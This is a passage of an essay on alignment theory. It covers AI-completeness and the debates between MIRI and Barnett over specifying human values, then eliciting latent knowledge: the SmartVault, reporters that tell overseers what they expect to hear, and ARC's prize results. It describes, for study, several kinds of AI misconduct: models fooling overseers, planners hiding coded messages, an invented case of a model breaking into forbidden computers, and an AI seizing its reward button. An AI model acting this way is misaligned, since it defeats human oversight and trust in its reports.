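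In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58% of the answers right, short of the 90% it needed for the main prize. For *WinoGrande* (2019), Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues paid online workers to write about 44,000 new problems of the same type, filtered out many that a program could solve by word association, and trained a language model on the rest. The model then got about 90% of the original questions right. On the new problems, the best models got at most 79%, while people got 94%.

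*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan and colleagues, 2022), which Davis and Morgenstern co-wrote, accepts that programs had beaten the test but not that they had acquired human common sense. So Levesque had been wrong about the reduction as well as the difficulty. If passing the test had meant thinking as people do, the 2019 programs would have had something close to human-level intelligence, but they were just good at working out what pronouns refer to.

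### Attempts at a formal theory

Several researchers have tried to make claims like Levesque's more rigorous by defining AI-completeness mathematically. Yampolskiy describes an early attempt from 2003 by Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who were working on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. They defined an AI problem by a set of instances, the probability of meeting each one, and the right answers, and required that some fraction of people be able to solve it. They called the problem hard if no current program solves it well enough within a given time and AI researchers agree that such a program would be hard to find. Yampolskiy remarks that this makes difficulty a matter of consensus. It also makes difficulty temporary, since a problem stops being hard once somebody writes such a program. That suits a website, which can change its puzzle, but it is an awkward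 basis for predicting how long alignment will take.

In *Towards a Theory of AI Completeness* (2007), Dafna Shahaf and Eyal Amir classified problems by how much of the work falls to a computer and how much to a person it can question. Suppose a company wants to label 10,000 photographs. A weak program has to ask the person about all of them, while a better one might ask about 50 and label the rest itself. As Yampolskiy explains, Shahaf and Amir allowed for people who take longer over longer questions, are right only some of the time, or try harder when paid more.

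They also gave a real reduction. A machine that understands speech can also understand writing if software first reads the text aloud. Understanding speech is therefore at least as hard as understanding writing, apart from the small amount of computation needed for the conversion. But the reduction doesn't show how hard either is. To show that labelling photographs needs a person, someone would have to prove that no program could do the person's share, and nobody has such a proof.

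Yampolskiy's own theory starts from an imaginary "human oracle" that can do anything any human mind can do. A problem is an AI problem if the oracle can solve it, and AI-complete if every other AI problem can also be efficiently converted into it. He argues that the Turing test is AI-complete because the judge can ask the machine about any AI problem, and the machine's reply will contain the solution. Chess is not AI-complete because a position on a small board can't encode much information.

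The problem with this proof is that a machine can pass for a person without matching every person. If a judge asks for a contract in Mandarin, most people would reply that they don't speak Mandarin, and a machine could give the same reply. The proof works if the machine must equal the best human at whatever the judge asks, but then the test requires general intelligence by definition. The reduction fails for the test that people actually run. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular sort of character, even though it was still bad at many things that the best people do well.

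Yampolskiy also quotes the 1992 encyclopedia's argument that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, and therefore "a complete Natural Language system will also be a complete Intelligent system." The conclusion doesn't follow, because a system could know everything in an encyclopedia and still be unable to run a business or keep to a plan for a month. The claim is much more plausible if "complete" means that the system understands whatever any person could understand, including a proof at the edge of mathematics, but language models haven't solved that problem. Claims that language is AI-complete have mostly been either narrow or broad in this way. Programs solved the narrow versions without having general intelligence. The broad versions may be true, but decades of failure at translation were never good evidence about them.

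### Doing what we mean

People have connected language with alignment in two opposite ways. Some argue that alignment requires understanding language. An AI can reliably do what its owner means only if it can work out what she means, so alignment is at least as hard as understanding language. This isn't quite true of intent alignment in Christiano's strict sense, which counts an AI as aligned if it is trying to help but has misunderstood. It is plausible for an AI that is also competent. This lower bound on the difficulty of alignment was enormous when Bar-Hillel's estimate seemed right, but it is small now that anyone can talk to a machine that mostly understands them.

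The opposite argument is that really understanding us would make a machine aligned. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore defended a version of it in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* against three stories about AI going wrong, which he called the Gobbling Psychopath, the Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip and the Smiley Tiling Berserker. In the nanny story, which the psychologist Gary Marcus had retold in the *New Yorker*, programmers tell a very powerful computer to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip.

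Loosemore thought the story contradicted itself. He argued that a machine that can't tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip is making a gross error of interpretation, and will make similar errors everywhere. It might not realise, for example, that a million amps would burn out its own circuits. Such a machine would never become powerful enough to put anyone on a drip, and a machine clever enough to do so would see that nobody had meant this. He proposed designs in which an AI checks every plan against a huge number of contextual constraints, and challenged his opponents to find a way for such a system to fail.

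This argument reduces alignment to intelligence. If it works, anyone who builds a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous has already done most of the work of aligning it, which puts an upper limit on the extra work alignment takes.

### Knowing and caring

Rob Bensinger replied in 2013 to an earlier essay in which Loosemore had made the argument. Bensinger has long worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. He agreed that a superintelligent machine would know exactly what its programmers had meant, but denied that this knowledge would change its goals. In the designs he had in mind, programmers write the goals while the AI is still simple, and it later improves itself. By the time it can understand what they meant, it is already pursuing the goals they wrote. Even if it predicted that turning everything into paperclips would horrify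 them, it could continue to do so.

MIRI's technical agenda argues that an AI that can figure out its designers' goals still needs something that makes it pursue them. Its example is that people know natural selection made sex pleasant because it leads to children, and they use contraceptives anyway.

Loosemore accused his opponents of believing in a "doctrine of logical infallibility", meaning that they imagined an AI so certain of its conclusions that it would ignore all protest. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* answered that this wasn't Yudkowsky's view. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky expects the AI to believe the protests and update its picture of what people want, but not to change its behavior, because nobody programmed it to want what its programmers want.

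Bensinger is right that understanding doesn't logically imply caring, but whether this answers Loosemore depends on how the machine gets its goals. If a programmer writes a goal as a formula and a separate part of the system does the understanding, the formula can be wrong however well the system understands people, and Bensinger's reply succeeds completely. If the goal is instead an English sentence, and the system acts on its best understanding of that sentence, then a machine that put people on a drip would be making a mistake about English, and Loosemore's complaint is fair. Someone would still have to work out how to build the second kind of machine, and Bensinger argued that anyone who discovered how to make an AI care about its programmers' true intentions would have solved the original problem, not avoided it.

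Language models resemble each machine in some ways. They receive instructions in English, and the same network interprets an instruction and chooses the response. But the network acts on instructions because of its training, and the people who train it can't write down or directly inspect what it has learned to aim at.

Bensinger also doubted that it would be any easier to make an AI fully understand the instruction "Be Friendly!" than to build friendliness into it directly. He meant this as a reason not to expect help from language, because getting the AI to understand the instruction first would only add work. But the comparison also implies that if developers have since found an unexpectedly easy way to get a machine to understand such phrases, describing friendliness to a machine was easier than it looked too. Whether they have depends on what counts as "fully" understanding.

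### What GPT-4 seemed to change

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made a claim of this kind about GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released that year. Barnett, who had worked on AI forecasting, wanted to know whether the model should make Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Nate Soares, who had run MIRI for many years, more optimistic. His argument depends on keeping apart three tasks that people often treat as one:

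- Understanding: the AI knows what people value, well enough to predict their judgements.
- Specifying: people have a function they can consult that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
- Caring: the AI acts to bring about the outcomes that deserve high ratings.

An AI that understands human values might not help anyone specify them, because it might lie when asked, or say nothing. Barnett accepted that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding human values, and had always expected the trouble to be getting it to care about them. But he claimed that MIRI had also expected specifying those values to be hard, and that GPT-4 could nearly do it. People can describe an outcome to GPT-4 and ask whether it is good, and the answer is usually about as sensible as an ordinary person's. Developers could, at least in principle, use a later model like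 it as the function that another machine tries to maximise.

Barnett found a good deal of support in older writings. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a man who wishes for a device to move his mother further from the centre of a burning building, and the device throws her out of it. Barnett reads this as a warning about how hard it is to extract everything that matters to us and put it into a wish. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, because Mickey's goal left out most of what Mickey cared about. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm argued from moral psychology and neuroeconomics that human values are complex and difficult to specify.

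Barnett guessed that MIRI had expected machines to learn language just before they reached general intelligence, too late to help with alignment. He pointed to a 2010 exchange in which somebody wrote that controlling Earth's destiny would be only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Yudkowsky replied "Well said" and said he hoped to remember the line. Bensinger agreed that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to be so good with language before it could match people at science in general.

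### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict which outcomes people would approve of. The point about complicated wishes was that designers need to get something complicated into the AI's preferences, and nobody has a dependable way to get anything in particular into them. On this view, better prediction is like better ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be part of the machine if anyone could build it, but improving them is no reason to expect the machine soon. He added that nobody at MIRI had foreseen GPT-4, so they hadn't phrased their old explanations to rule out the misreading.

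He also doubted that the function would be as useful as Barnett thought. Something physical has to compute the AI's ratings. If that is a person pressing a button, a capable AI might find that it gets the highest rating by drugging the person or seizing the button. Barnett replied that he was more optimistic about supervision, because people can usually judge work more easily than they can do it, and they can use other, less agent-like programs to help them check it.

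Bensinger said the wish-granting device didn't have to be bad at language. Even if somebody attached it to an excellent conversationalist, he said, they would still have to get the right content into its goals. He thought GPT-4 should make MIRI more hopeful only if MIRI had once believed that poor language skills were a large part of the problem, and its first research agenda, in 2014, had explicitly said otherwise. The cauldron was a toy problem for theorists, not a forecast that real machines would flood rooms. It was meant to show that nobody could write a simple formal description of a powerful system that fills a cauldron and then stops, even though this sounds easy.

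Soares argued that even specifying was harder than Barnett supposed. GPT-4 can say what to do if a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but Soares thought the hard part was picking out something that would still be good if an extremely powerful system pushed it as far as it could go. Ordinary people can't do this just by answering questions about dilemmas, so a model that answers as well as they do can't either. As a test of this ability, he proposed training a model only on text written before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next few generations of models to come up with something like coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's plan for working out what humanity would want on reflection. Soares also said he had always considered specifying the smaller part of the problem, less than a fifth of it.

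The two sides partly meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked, while MIRI's writers often meant what people would want after a great deal of reflection. Switching to the second meaning changes what counts as a solution, and Barnett anticipated this. He argued that MIRI's older essays hadn't required more than ordinary human judgement, and that Yudkowsky has said he would settle for an AI that almost certainly doesn't kill everyone.

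A passage of MIRI's 2017 agenda, quoted by Barnett, supports both sides. It says that writing out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form is "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks, which supports Barnett's claim that MIRI counted specifying goals as a serious difficulty. But it also says that a machine smart enough to figure out the intended goals isn't enough, as MIRI claims, and that machines might learn values from examples as they learn to recognise cats, which is the kind of solution Barnett thinks GPT-4 provides. Language models therefore removed a difficulty that MIRI had described, though not the one it considered the largest. If Soares is right that specifying goals is less than a fifth of the work of alignment, an easy way of doing it leaves more than four fifths of the work.

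### Whether good specifications make caring easier

The dispute over who predicted what is less important than whether the function helps make an AI care about human values. One reader summarized Barnett's case in terms of description length, and Barnett accepted the summary as fair. If human values take a very long description, training is unlikely to put them into an AI by luck. But if a trustworthy model already contains the description, the target can be as short as "ask the model what is good and do that".

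Somebody objected that "phone a stranger and ask what is good" is also short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others replied that the comparison was unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a model inside the system could follow every step of the system's reasoning.

Another commenter's more technical objection is that better understanding makes every goal easier to describe, so it makes an AI more likely to care about the good goal only if it shortens that goal's description more than its rivals'. The argument assumes that training favours simple goals, with each extra bit needed to describe a goal halving its chance of emerging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI with a crude picture of the world needs 1,010 bits to describe the good goal and 1,000 to describe some harmful rival. The rival is then 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times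 as likely. An AI with a far better picture of the world might need only 30 bits for the good goal, but if it needs only 20 for the rival, the odds are the same. Nobody in the discussion had a way to measure this for a real model, and it is uncertain whether training works by anything like this rule.

Language can help in more ordinary ways. When Bensinger asked for a concrete example, one participant suggested making systems reason in written sentences, so that a person can read the reasoning and object. This became realistic only because machines got good at language. Written reasoning doesn't make an AI care about anything, but it gives people a better chance of noticing when an AI doesn't care.

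A year later, Barnett thought he had worded the post carelessly and restated its main point without mentioning MIRI. He said that around 2015 many people on LessWrong expected a general AI to take its goal literally and pursue it to a disastrous extreme, but that current models usually do what the user meant. This claim concerns behaviour as well as comprehension, so it can be tested on later models.

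### When a model oversteps its instructions

Suppose a company asks an AI model to look for security holes in one of its computers and forbids it to touch any others. In this invented example, an older model breaks into a neighbouring computer anyway in 5 runs out of 100, and a newer model that is better at English does so in 20 out of 100.

These would look like failures of intent alignment. Poor English would be an unlikely cause, because the newer model's better language skills should have made it less likely to misread its instructions.

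But some of the rise might reflect greater skill, since a model has to be skilled as well as willing to break into a computer. The newer model might also have lost track of its limits during a long task, or filled a gap in the instructions with a bad guess, which would make it more like Christiano's mistaken assistant than Bensinger's genie.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by describing each out-of-scope action to the same model in a fresh conversation and asking whether the instructions allowed it. If the model answers no in 95 of 100 cases, it could usually recognise the limit but crossed it anyway, so better comprehension would have prevented few of the failures. If it answers no in only 40, ambiguous instructions or weak understanding may explain most of them. Even the first result would not show whether the model had registered the limit when it acted.

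If the model recognised the limit and crossed it anyway, Barnett could still be right about specifying, because he didn't claim that anyone had solved the problem of making a model care. But the result would count against Loosemore's stronger hope that a machine competent enough to do serious harm would, because of that competence, do what people meant. It wouldn't show that the model was indifferent to human wishes in general, since it might still do what its users intended in the great majority of ordinary tasks.

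### After the other problem is solved

Suppose someone in 2005 argued that alignment was at least as hard as understanding language, and that language was decades away. Her reduction may still be correct, but once machines understand language, the inequality for dates no longer limits her forecast. The numerator is then 100%, so the upper bound is at least 100% whatever she thinks about translation.

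She could defend the argument by saying that machines don't fully understand language, since full understanding includes grasping what people would endorse after reflection. Perhaps it does. But that problem is close to ethics and isn't the one that defeated Bar-Hillel and his successors, so she can't use their failures as evidence that it is hard. She needs new reasons to think that it is hard and that every solution to alignment would also solve it.

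The success of language models does not prove that alignment is easy. How encouraging it should be depends on how closely related someone thought the two problems were. Take again the person who gave alignment a 40% chance of being easy and language a 20% chance, and treated the two as independent. Learning of the reduction lowered her figure for alignment to about 12%. If she now learns that language is easy, then either both problems are easy (originally 8%) or only language is (originally 12%). Her figure for alignment goes back to 8/20, or 40%, where it was before she heard the argument.

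Someone else might start from the same 40% for alignment being easy and 20% for language being easy, but think the two problems are hard for the same reasons. He might give 15% to both being easy, 25% to only alignment being easy, 5% to only language being easy and 55% to both being hard. The reduction rules out the 25% case, which lowers his figure for alignment to 15/75, or 20%. When language turns out to be easy, that figure rises to 15/20, or 75%.

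MIRI's writers say that predicting people and shaping an AI's preferences are very different problems. If they have always thought so, the success of language models should leave them about as worried about alignment as before. People who thought alignment was hard mainly because machines would never understand what we mean have the most reason to change their minds.

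## Every solution or only the known methods: getting an AI to report what it knows

When nobody can check an AI's answer, it is hard to tell whether the AI has reported what it worked out or only what its users would expect to hear. Christiano, Cotra and Xu named this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), which they wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Christiano. They thought ELK might contain most of the real difficulty of alignment.

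"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers several methods for solving ELK, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, and finds that each could fail in some imaginable case. Even if alignment requires solving ELK, these failures don't establish that alignment is hard, because they are failures of particular methods and the argument has to cover every way of aligning an AI.

### The SmartVault

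The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many devices, such as doors and robot arms, that can stop a thief if operated in the right order. The owner can't operate them herself, so she trains an AI to do it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A planner uses the predictor to test many sequences, and the AI carries out one whose predicted video people like.

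A video leaves things out. Suppose one sequence of actions stops the thief, and the video shows the diamond on its pedestal. Another lets the thief put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and take the real one. The two videos look the same, so people rate them equally, and the AI may well choose the second plan. If the owner installed more cameras, the AI would search for plans that look good on all of them.

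To predict the second video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the screen internally. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest adding a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answers were honest, the owner could reject the second plan without understanding how the theft worked.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" has no formal definition of what a model "knows" and tries to avoid needing one by counting only clear failures. For a failure to count, the question must be about something concrete that people understand, the answer must be plainly wrong, and the model must have had the right answer available. In one example, a thief steals a diamond and puts a screen in front of the security camera to hide the theft. If the predictor calculates what the screen will look like while the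 reporter denies the theft, the reporter has failed on any reasonable definition of knowledge.

### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train the reporter is to ask it about scenes so simple that people are sure what happened, reward right answers, and hope it will also be honest about harder scenes. But at least two very different reporters would do well in this training.

The "direct translator" looks up the answer in the predictor's calculations and puts it into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The "human simulator" looks only at the video and the actions, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

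Suppose the training uses 10,000 simple scenes and people label all of them correctly. Both reporters score 10,000, so no rule based only on their answers can separate them. If people mislabel 50 scenes and the simulator predicts their mistakes, it still scores 10,000, while the honest translator scores 9,950. For the plan with the screen, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. An owner who relied on the simulator would reward the AI for fooling her.

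### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by playing a game in which a builder proposes a way of training the reporter and a breaker describes a case where that training would produce a dishonest one. The builder can object that the case is inconsistent, but not merely that it is unlikely. The training must also need only a little more computation than training the AI without a reporter. They set this strict standard because they feared that a method that works on AI of about human ability might fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another.

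In one round, the builder has a person operate the SmartVault and try to fool the people watching, then uses this saboteur's account as the correct answer. Suppose people could think of 100 software flaws in the camera. The saboteur exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, checks them and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitated the observer would be penalized in training. But the breaker can describe a reporter that checks for all 100 flaws. It does well in training, then misses an attack based on an undiscovered fact about transistors.

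The builder next gives people AI assistants that extend human knowledge, so that the saboteur can use newer tricks. The breaker replies that training a network to make predictions may take much less compute than finding explanations people can follow. A future version of AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might need far less compute to train than a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. With the same compute, the predictor would have learned things that the assistants had not yet worked out.

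So the builder tries "imitative generalisation", which searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. The breaker answers that the best picture may not include diamonds or robbers. This problem is called ontology mismatch: the AI's concepts don't line up with ours. People might think of solid objects where the AI thinks of atoms, but Christiano and colleagues worry more about messier cases, in which the AI's internal quantities match no concept that people would recognise. They compare this to receiving the code of a simulation of our universe, which would predict everything but still leave someone to find the diamond in it.

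In the remaining rounds, the builder accepts that both reporters may give the same answers in training and looks for another reason to prefer the translator. For example, the builder might penalise reporters that use a lot of computation, since simulating a person seems like more work than looking something up. The breaker replies that translation can get harder as the predictor becomes more complicated, while simulating a person takes about the same amount of work, so for a complicated enough predictor the simulator uses less computation.

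All of these methods failed in the game. But Christiano and colleagues said that several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of the human simulator, and that they were no longer sure whether ELK had one fundamental difficulty or just a series of technical ones.

### Whether solving ELK would be enough

Christiano and colleagues suggest that solving ELK might be most of what is needed to write down a goal that would be safe to give a very powerful AI. This is surprising because they mean "narrow" elicitation, which covers only straightforward questions. Suppose somebody replaces your chair with an identical one. An AI that thinks in terms of physical fields may have no use for the idea of "the same chair", but it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. A narrow solution has to get this right, but it doesn't have to explain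 concepts that people lack or settle whether an object that an AI has built from scratch counts as a strawberry.

The appendices to "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" explain how honest answers to simple questions could guide an AI. A woman who can't say what the far future should be like can still compare two versions of tomorrow. If she has eaten and is unharmed in one and has missed a meal in the other, she would rather let the first future self make her decisions. To compare them, she needs honest answers to questions such as whether the contented person on the camera is really her and not an actor. The self she picks then makes the same kind of choice about the day after. Eventually the chain reaches people who have learned enough to judge the far future, and the AI acts on its best guess about what they would want. Until then, it mainly needs to keep people safe and their options open. Like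 coherent extrapolated volition, the plan leaves most ethical questions to wiser successors.

Small mistakes could add up along the chain. If each day carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of an irreversible mistake, the chance of getting through ten years without one would be 0.999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 2.6%. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this kind of risk, because their choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. This is fair, but it shows only that the plan is no worse than ordinary life in this respect.

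Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) treats manipulation that nobody would notice as a greater concern. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows a woman a ten-second advertisement, and five years later she decides to devote her life to making paperclips. Answers to narrow questions wouldn't expose the trick, because she couldn't understand why it worked. The report tentatively proposes comparing her with the people she might have become after watching other advertisements. If nearly all of them think paperclips unimportant, the AI should give little weight to the one who disagrees. This would require the AI to say what would have happened in many hypothetical cases, which the report says may go beyond ELK. A good goal also doesn't guarantee that training will produce an AI that pursues it, though the report says the techniques that solve ELK should help there too.

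Some readers found another gap: the reporter reads the predictor, but the planner may know something that the predictor doesn't. This knowledge can be hard to recover from the planner's actions, just as plagiarism can be hard to detect from the essay alone. For example, the planner might choose a sequence of actions that contains a coded message to a thief. The predictor sees the sequence but may be unable to decode the message, in which case even a perfectly honest reporter would miss it.

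One reply is to make the planner, the predictor and the reporter small branches of one large network, so that the reporter has access to nearly everything the planner uses. Christiano and colleagues had noted in a footnote that they would want to solve ELK for every part of the system that learns. So the objection adds a condition to the claim that ELK is enough, rather than refuting it. Whoever applies the solution must have access to the whole system.

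The plan uses a solution to ELK to solve alignment, so even if it works, it gives only an upper bound on how hard alignment is.

### Whether alignment requires ELK

A lower bound needs the reverse argument, that a solution to alignment would give a solution to ELK. The 2021 report's evidence for this concerns the methods people already hoped to use. In debate, AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In amplification, people use AI assistants to break a hard question into easier ones. In recursive reward modelling, AIs help people judge the work of other AIs, and developers use those judgements as training rewards.

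All these methods rely on people's judgement and use AI to improve it. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are as honest and capable as anyone could hope within their budget. The predictor might still have learned something that the assistants haven't, and then a judge who had heard everything they could tell her would approve the plan with the screen.

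This is a good criticism of the three methods, but by itself it supports only a claim about known methods. Christiano and colleagues come close to acknowledging this when they say that some optimists seem to expect ELK to be easy in practice, while others seem to expect that weaker AIs, whose work people can follow, will be enough to get us to a safer position. They add that nobody they have spoken to expects ELK to be a real problem that we never fix and don't mind about. That is a reasonable summary of opinion in 2021, but it isn't an argument that a solution to alignment must contain a solution to ELK. They also say they aren't claiming that aligning powerful AI requires their worst-case research method.

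A better argument for necessity applies the sealed-box test to an intent-aligned AI. If the AI can talk, its owner can ask it where the diamond is. It is trying to do what she wants, and she wants the truth, so it will try to tell her the truth. The translation requires only asking a question. The argument doesn't depend on how the AI was built, so it covers every method of building an intent-aligned AI that can talk, including methods nobody has thought of.

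The AI still has to be able to say what it knows. A loyal guard dog may know from the smell that last night's visitor was a stranger, but it can't tell its owner. Similarly, one part of a network may use information that doesn't reach the part that writes the answers, so that the AI tries to tell the truth and fails. Such an AI would still count as aligned in Christiano's sense.

The owner would also have solved ELK only for this AI. Christiano and colleagues want a recipe that makes any model report what it knows, however it was trained, with little extra compute. A method that reliably produced aligned AIs of one design wouldn't provide that recipe for other designs. An aligned AI might be clever enough to invent the recipe, but then a trustworthy superhuman researcher would be doing the work, and the failures of human researchers in 2021 would be weak evidence of how hard the task was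 for it. The pessimist's argument from uploading has the same flaw.

Some aligned AIs would leave almost nothing to elicit. Developers could train an AI to predict what careful people would forecast instead of what the camera will show, so that it learned little that people couldn't work out. Or they could restrict the SmartVault to plans that its owner can understand. Christiano and colleagues considered this second restriction, but feared that someone else would build an unrestricted system if it worked much better. This worry is serious, but it changes what counts as a solution from an aligned AI to an aligned AI that can keep up with unaligned rivals.

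The necessity argument therefore conflates two versions of ELK, getting honest answers from a particular system and finding a worst-case recipe. An aligned AI that can talk would usually answer honestly about what it knows, but it need not provide the recipe. The builder's defeats are evidence about how hard the recipe is to find, and they don't show that honest answers are hard to get from any particular system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recipe takes 5,000 researcher-years, that getting honest answers from one system takes 30, and that the translation from alignment to honest answers takes 5. The lower bound on aligning that system is then 30 minus 5, or 25 researcher-years, not 4,995.

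### Translation, science and the worst case

Some critics argue that ELK isn't a distinct problem, because it reduces to one of two others depending on what the reporter should report. If it should report what is really happening in the vault, even where the predictor is mistaken, it has to find things out about the world, and training it amounts to automating science. If it should report what the predictor has concluded, right or wrong, it has to translate the workings of a network into English. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what the parts of a neural network compute, are already trying to do this.

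The second description fits the 2021 report better, since the report counts a wrong answer as a failure only if the model knew the right one. But the critics point out that translation is harder than it sounds, because the human answers don't show which of the network's internal quantities they correspond to. Suppose the network has a million internal quantities, each of which is "on" or "off" at random in any scene, and people answer a yes-or-no question about each of 20 scenes. The chance that a given quantity matches all 20 answers is 1 in 2²⁰, or about 1 in a million, so we should expect about one to match by luck. If the reporter may also use rules such as "quantities 5 and 812 agree", we should expect nearly half a million of the roughly half a trillion possible pairs to match by luck.

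With 60 answers, these lucky matches would almost certainly disappear. But more answers of the same kind wouldn't remove the human simulator, because its matches aren't luck. The critics would instead track each of the network's concepts from when it first forms and train the reporter to copy interpretability experts, who look inside the network. The reporter would copy the experts' mistakes too, but its answers would at least have to depend on how the network works. If the critics are right, ELK is roughly as hard as interpretability, though that doesn't establish how hard either one is.

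ELK might also be impossible in the worst case but manageable in practice. A language model learns from human writing, so its concepts may stay close enough to ours for translation to work. AI assistants might also be able to do science cheaply enough to keep up with the predictor, in which case ELK would be more a way to save money than a necessity.

A predictor with unlimited computing power would do best to track every molecule in the room, so at some level of ability human concepts stop being the most useful ones. Nobody knows whether models will become dangerous before or after that point. Even if researchers found that larger models had more human-like concepts, the trend could later reverse. But the argument that alignment is hard because eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is hard works only if ELK is hard for the systems people will actually build, and the breaker's hypothetical counterexamples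 don't establish that.

### The prize

Christiano and colleagues hoped to be much closer to solving ELK by the end of 2022, or at least to understand clearly what made it difficult. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

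ARC gave prizes to proposals that overcame every counterexample it had listed so far, and then described a new counterexample, so winning a prize didn't mean solving ELK. Sam Marks, for example, won a prize for the idea that a training rule might penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world has hardly changed. Suppose a thief puts up the screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, and so on until the tenth attempt, when it goes up between two frames of the video. The honest translator gives much the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator answers that the diamond has gone in the first nine cases and is safe in the tenth.

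The problem is that applying the rule requires a way to tell when the world has hardly changed, and the natural test is whether the predictor's internal state has hardly changed. The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then barely change the list but greatly change the world it describes, so the honest reporter's answers would change greatly too.

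The largest group of prizewinners proposed rewarding the reporter for answers that help another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers seem likely to help, but a reporter could also use its answers as a code. For example, the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions that nobody can check, such as questions about the dark side of the moon, can carry any of 2²⁰ (over a million) messages, whether or not they are true. Some proposals tried to prevent this by checking that the answers were consistent with each other. To defeat those proposals, ARC had to assume that some unchecked details would remain free to vary, which it described as a substantial extra assumption.

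The Alignment Research Center reported that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered, and that a few families of proposals covered about 90% of submissions. The 197 entries therefore amounted to far fewer independent attempts. They may have overlapped because there are few promising ideas to find, but the entrants had also all read the same report, which described the problem in terms of a predictor and a reporter. Two months of proposals within that framework are weak evidence about ideas outside it.

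The prize produced no solution, and researchers were still working on ELK in 2026. The counterexamples show fairly precisely how particular methods can fail, which was one aim of the 2021 report. It is less clear whether they show why the problem is hard, because the later ones rely on increasingly specific assumptions about the predictor.

### Experiments with language models

Other researchers have tried to get hidden knowledge out of real language models. How much their successes count depends on whether they would carry over to stronger models. Under the rules of a play-money prediction market, *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026*, evidence that ELK is easy in some current models isn't enough to show that it is no longer a major problem, unless there is a strong reason to expect the same of much more powerful models.

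The usual tool is a probe, a simple formula that scores statements for truth based on a model's internal activity. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested probes on models they had trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In sums, for example, the models accepted answers whose first digit was one too high when the name was "Bob". They made 96 such models, one for each combination of eight language models and 12 sets of questions.

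They fitted the probes to Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. They measured accuracy as the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes fitted to Bob's own answers got 0.53 on average, and probes fitted to the right answers in Alice's cases got 0.87. The best method got 0.79, which recovers about 75% of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than those it was fitted to. A separate detector, built without any of Bob's answers, distinguished his cases from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95.

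These results are encouraging for the simple strategy of training on easy questions, because the probes' outputs mostly matched the truth rather than what Bob would say. But the experiments tested an easy version of ELK. The researchers knew the right answers, the errors followed simple rules that the researchers had taught the models, and the questions were about topics such as sums and cities, for which people and models both had concepts.

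Some methods don't need correct answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one that gives a set of examples the labels that fit together best according to the model itself. It works only when the concept is already prominent in the model. When the researchers pretended to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to pick the better poem, the method did no better than guessing. They also studied a task at which language models are far better than people, telling whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post. The models performed below their best when prompted with people's unreliable labels. This task comes closer to ELK's central difficulty, because the models are better at it than the people labelling the examples, although the researchers could still look up who had written each post.

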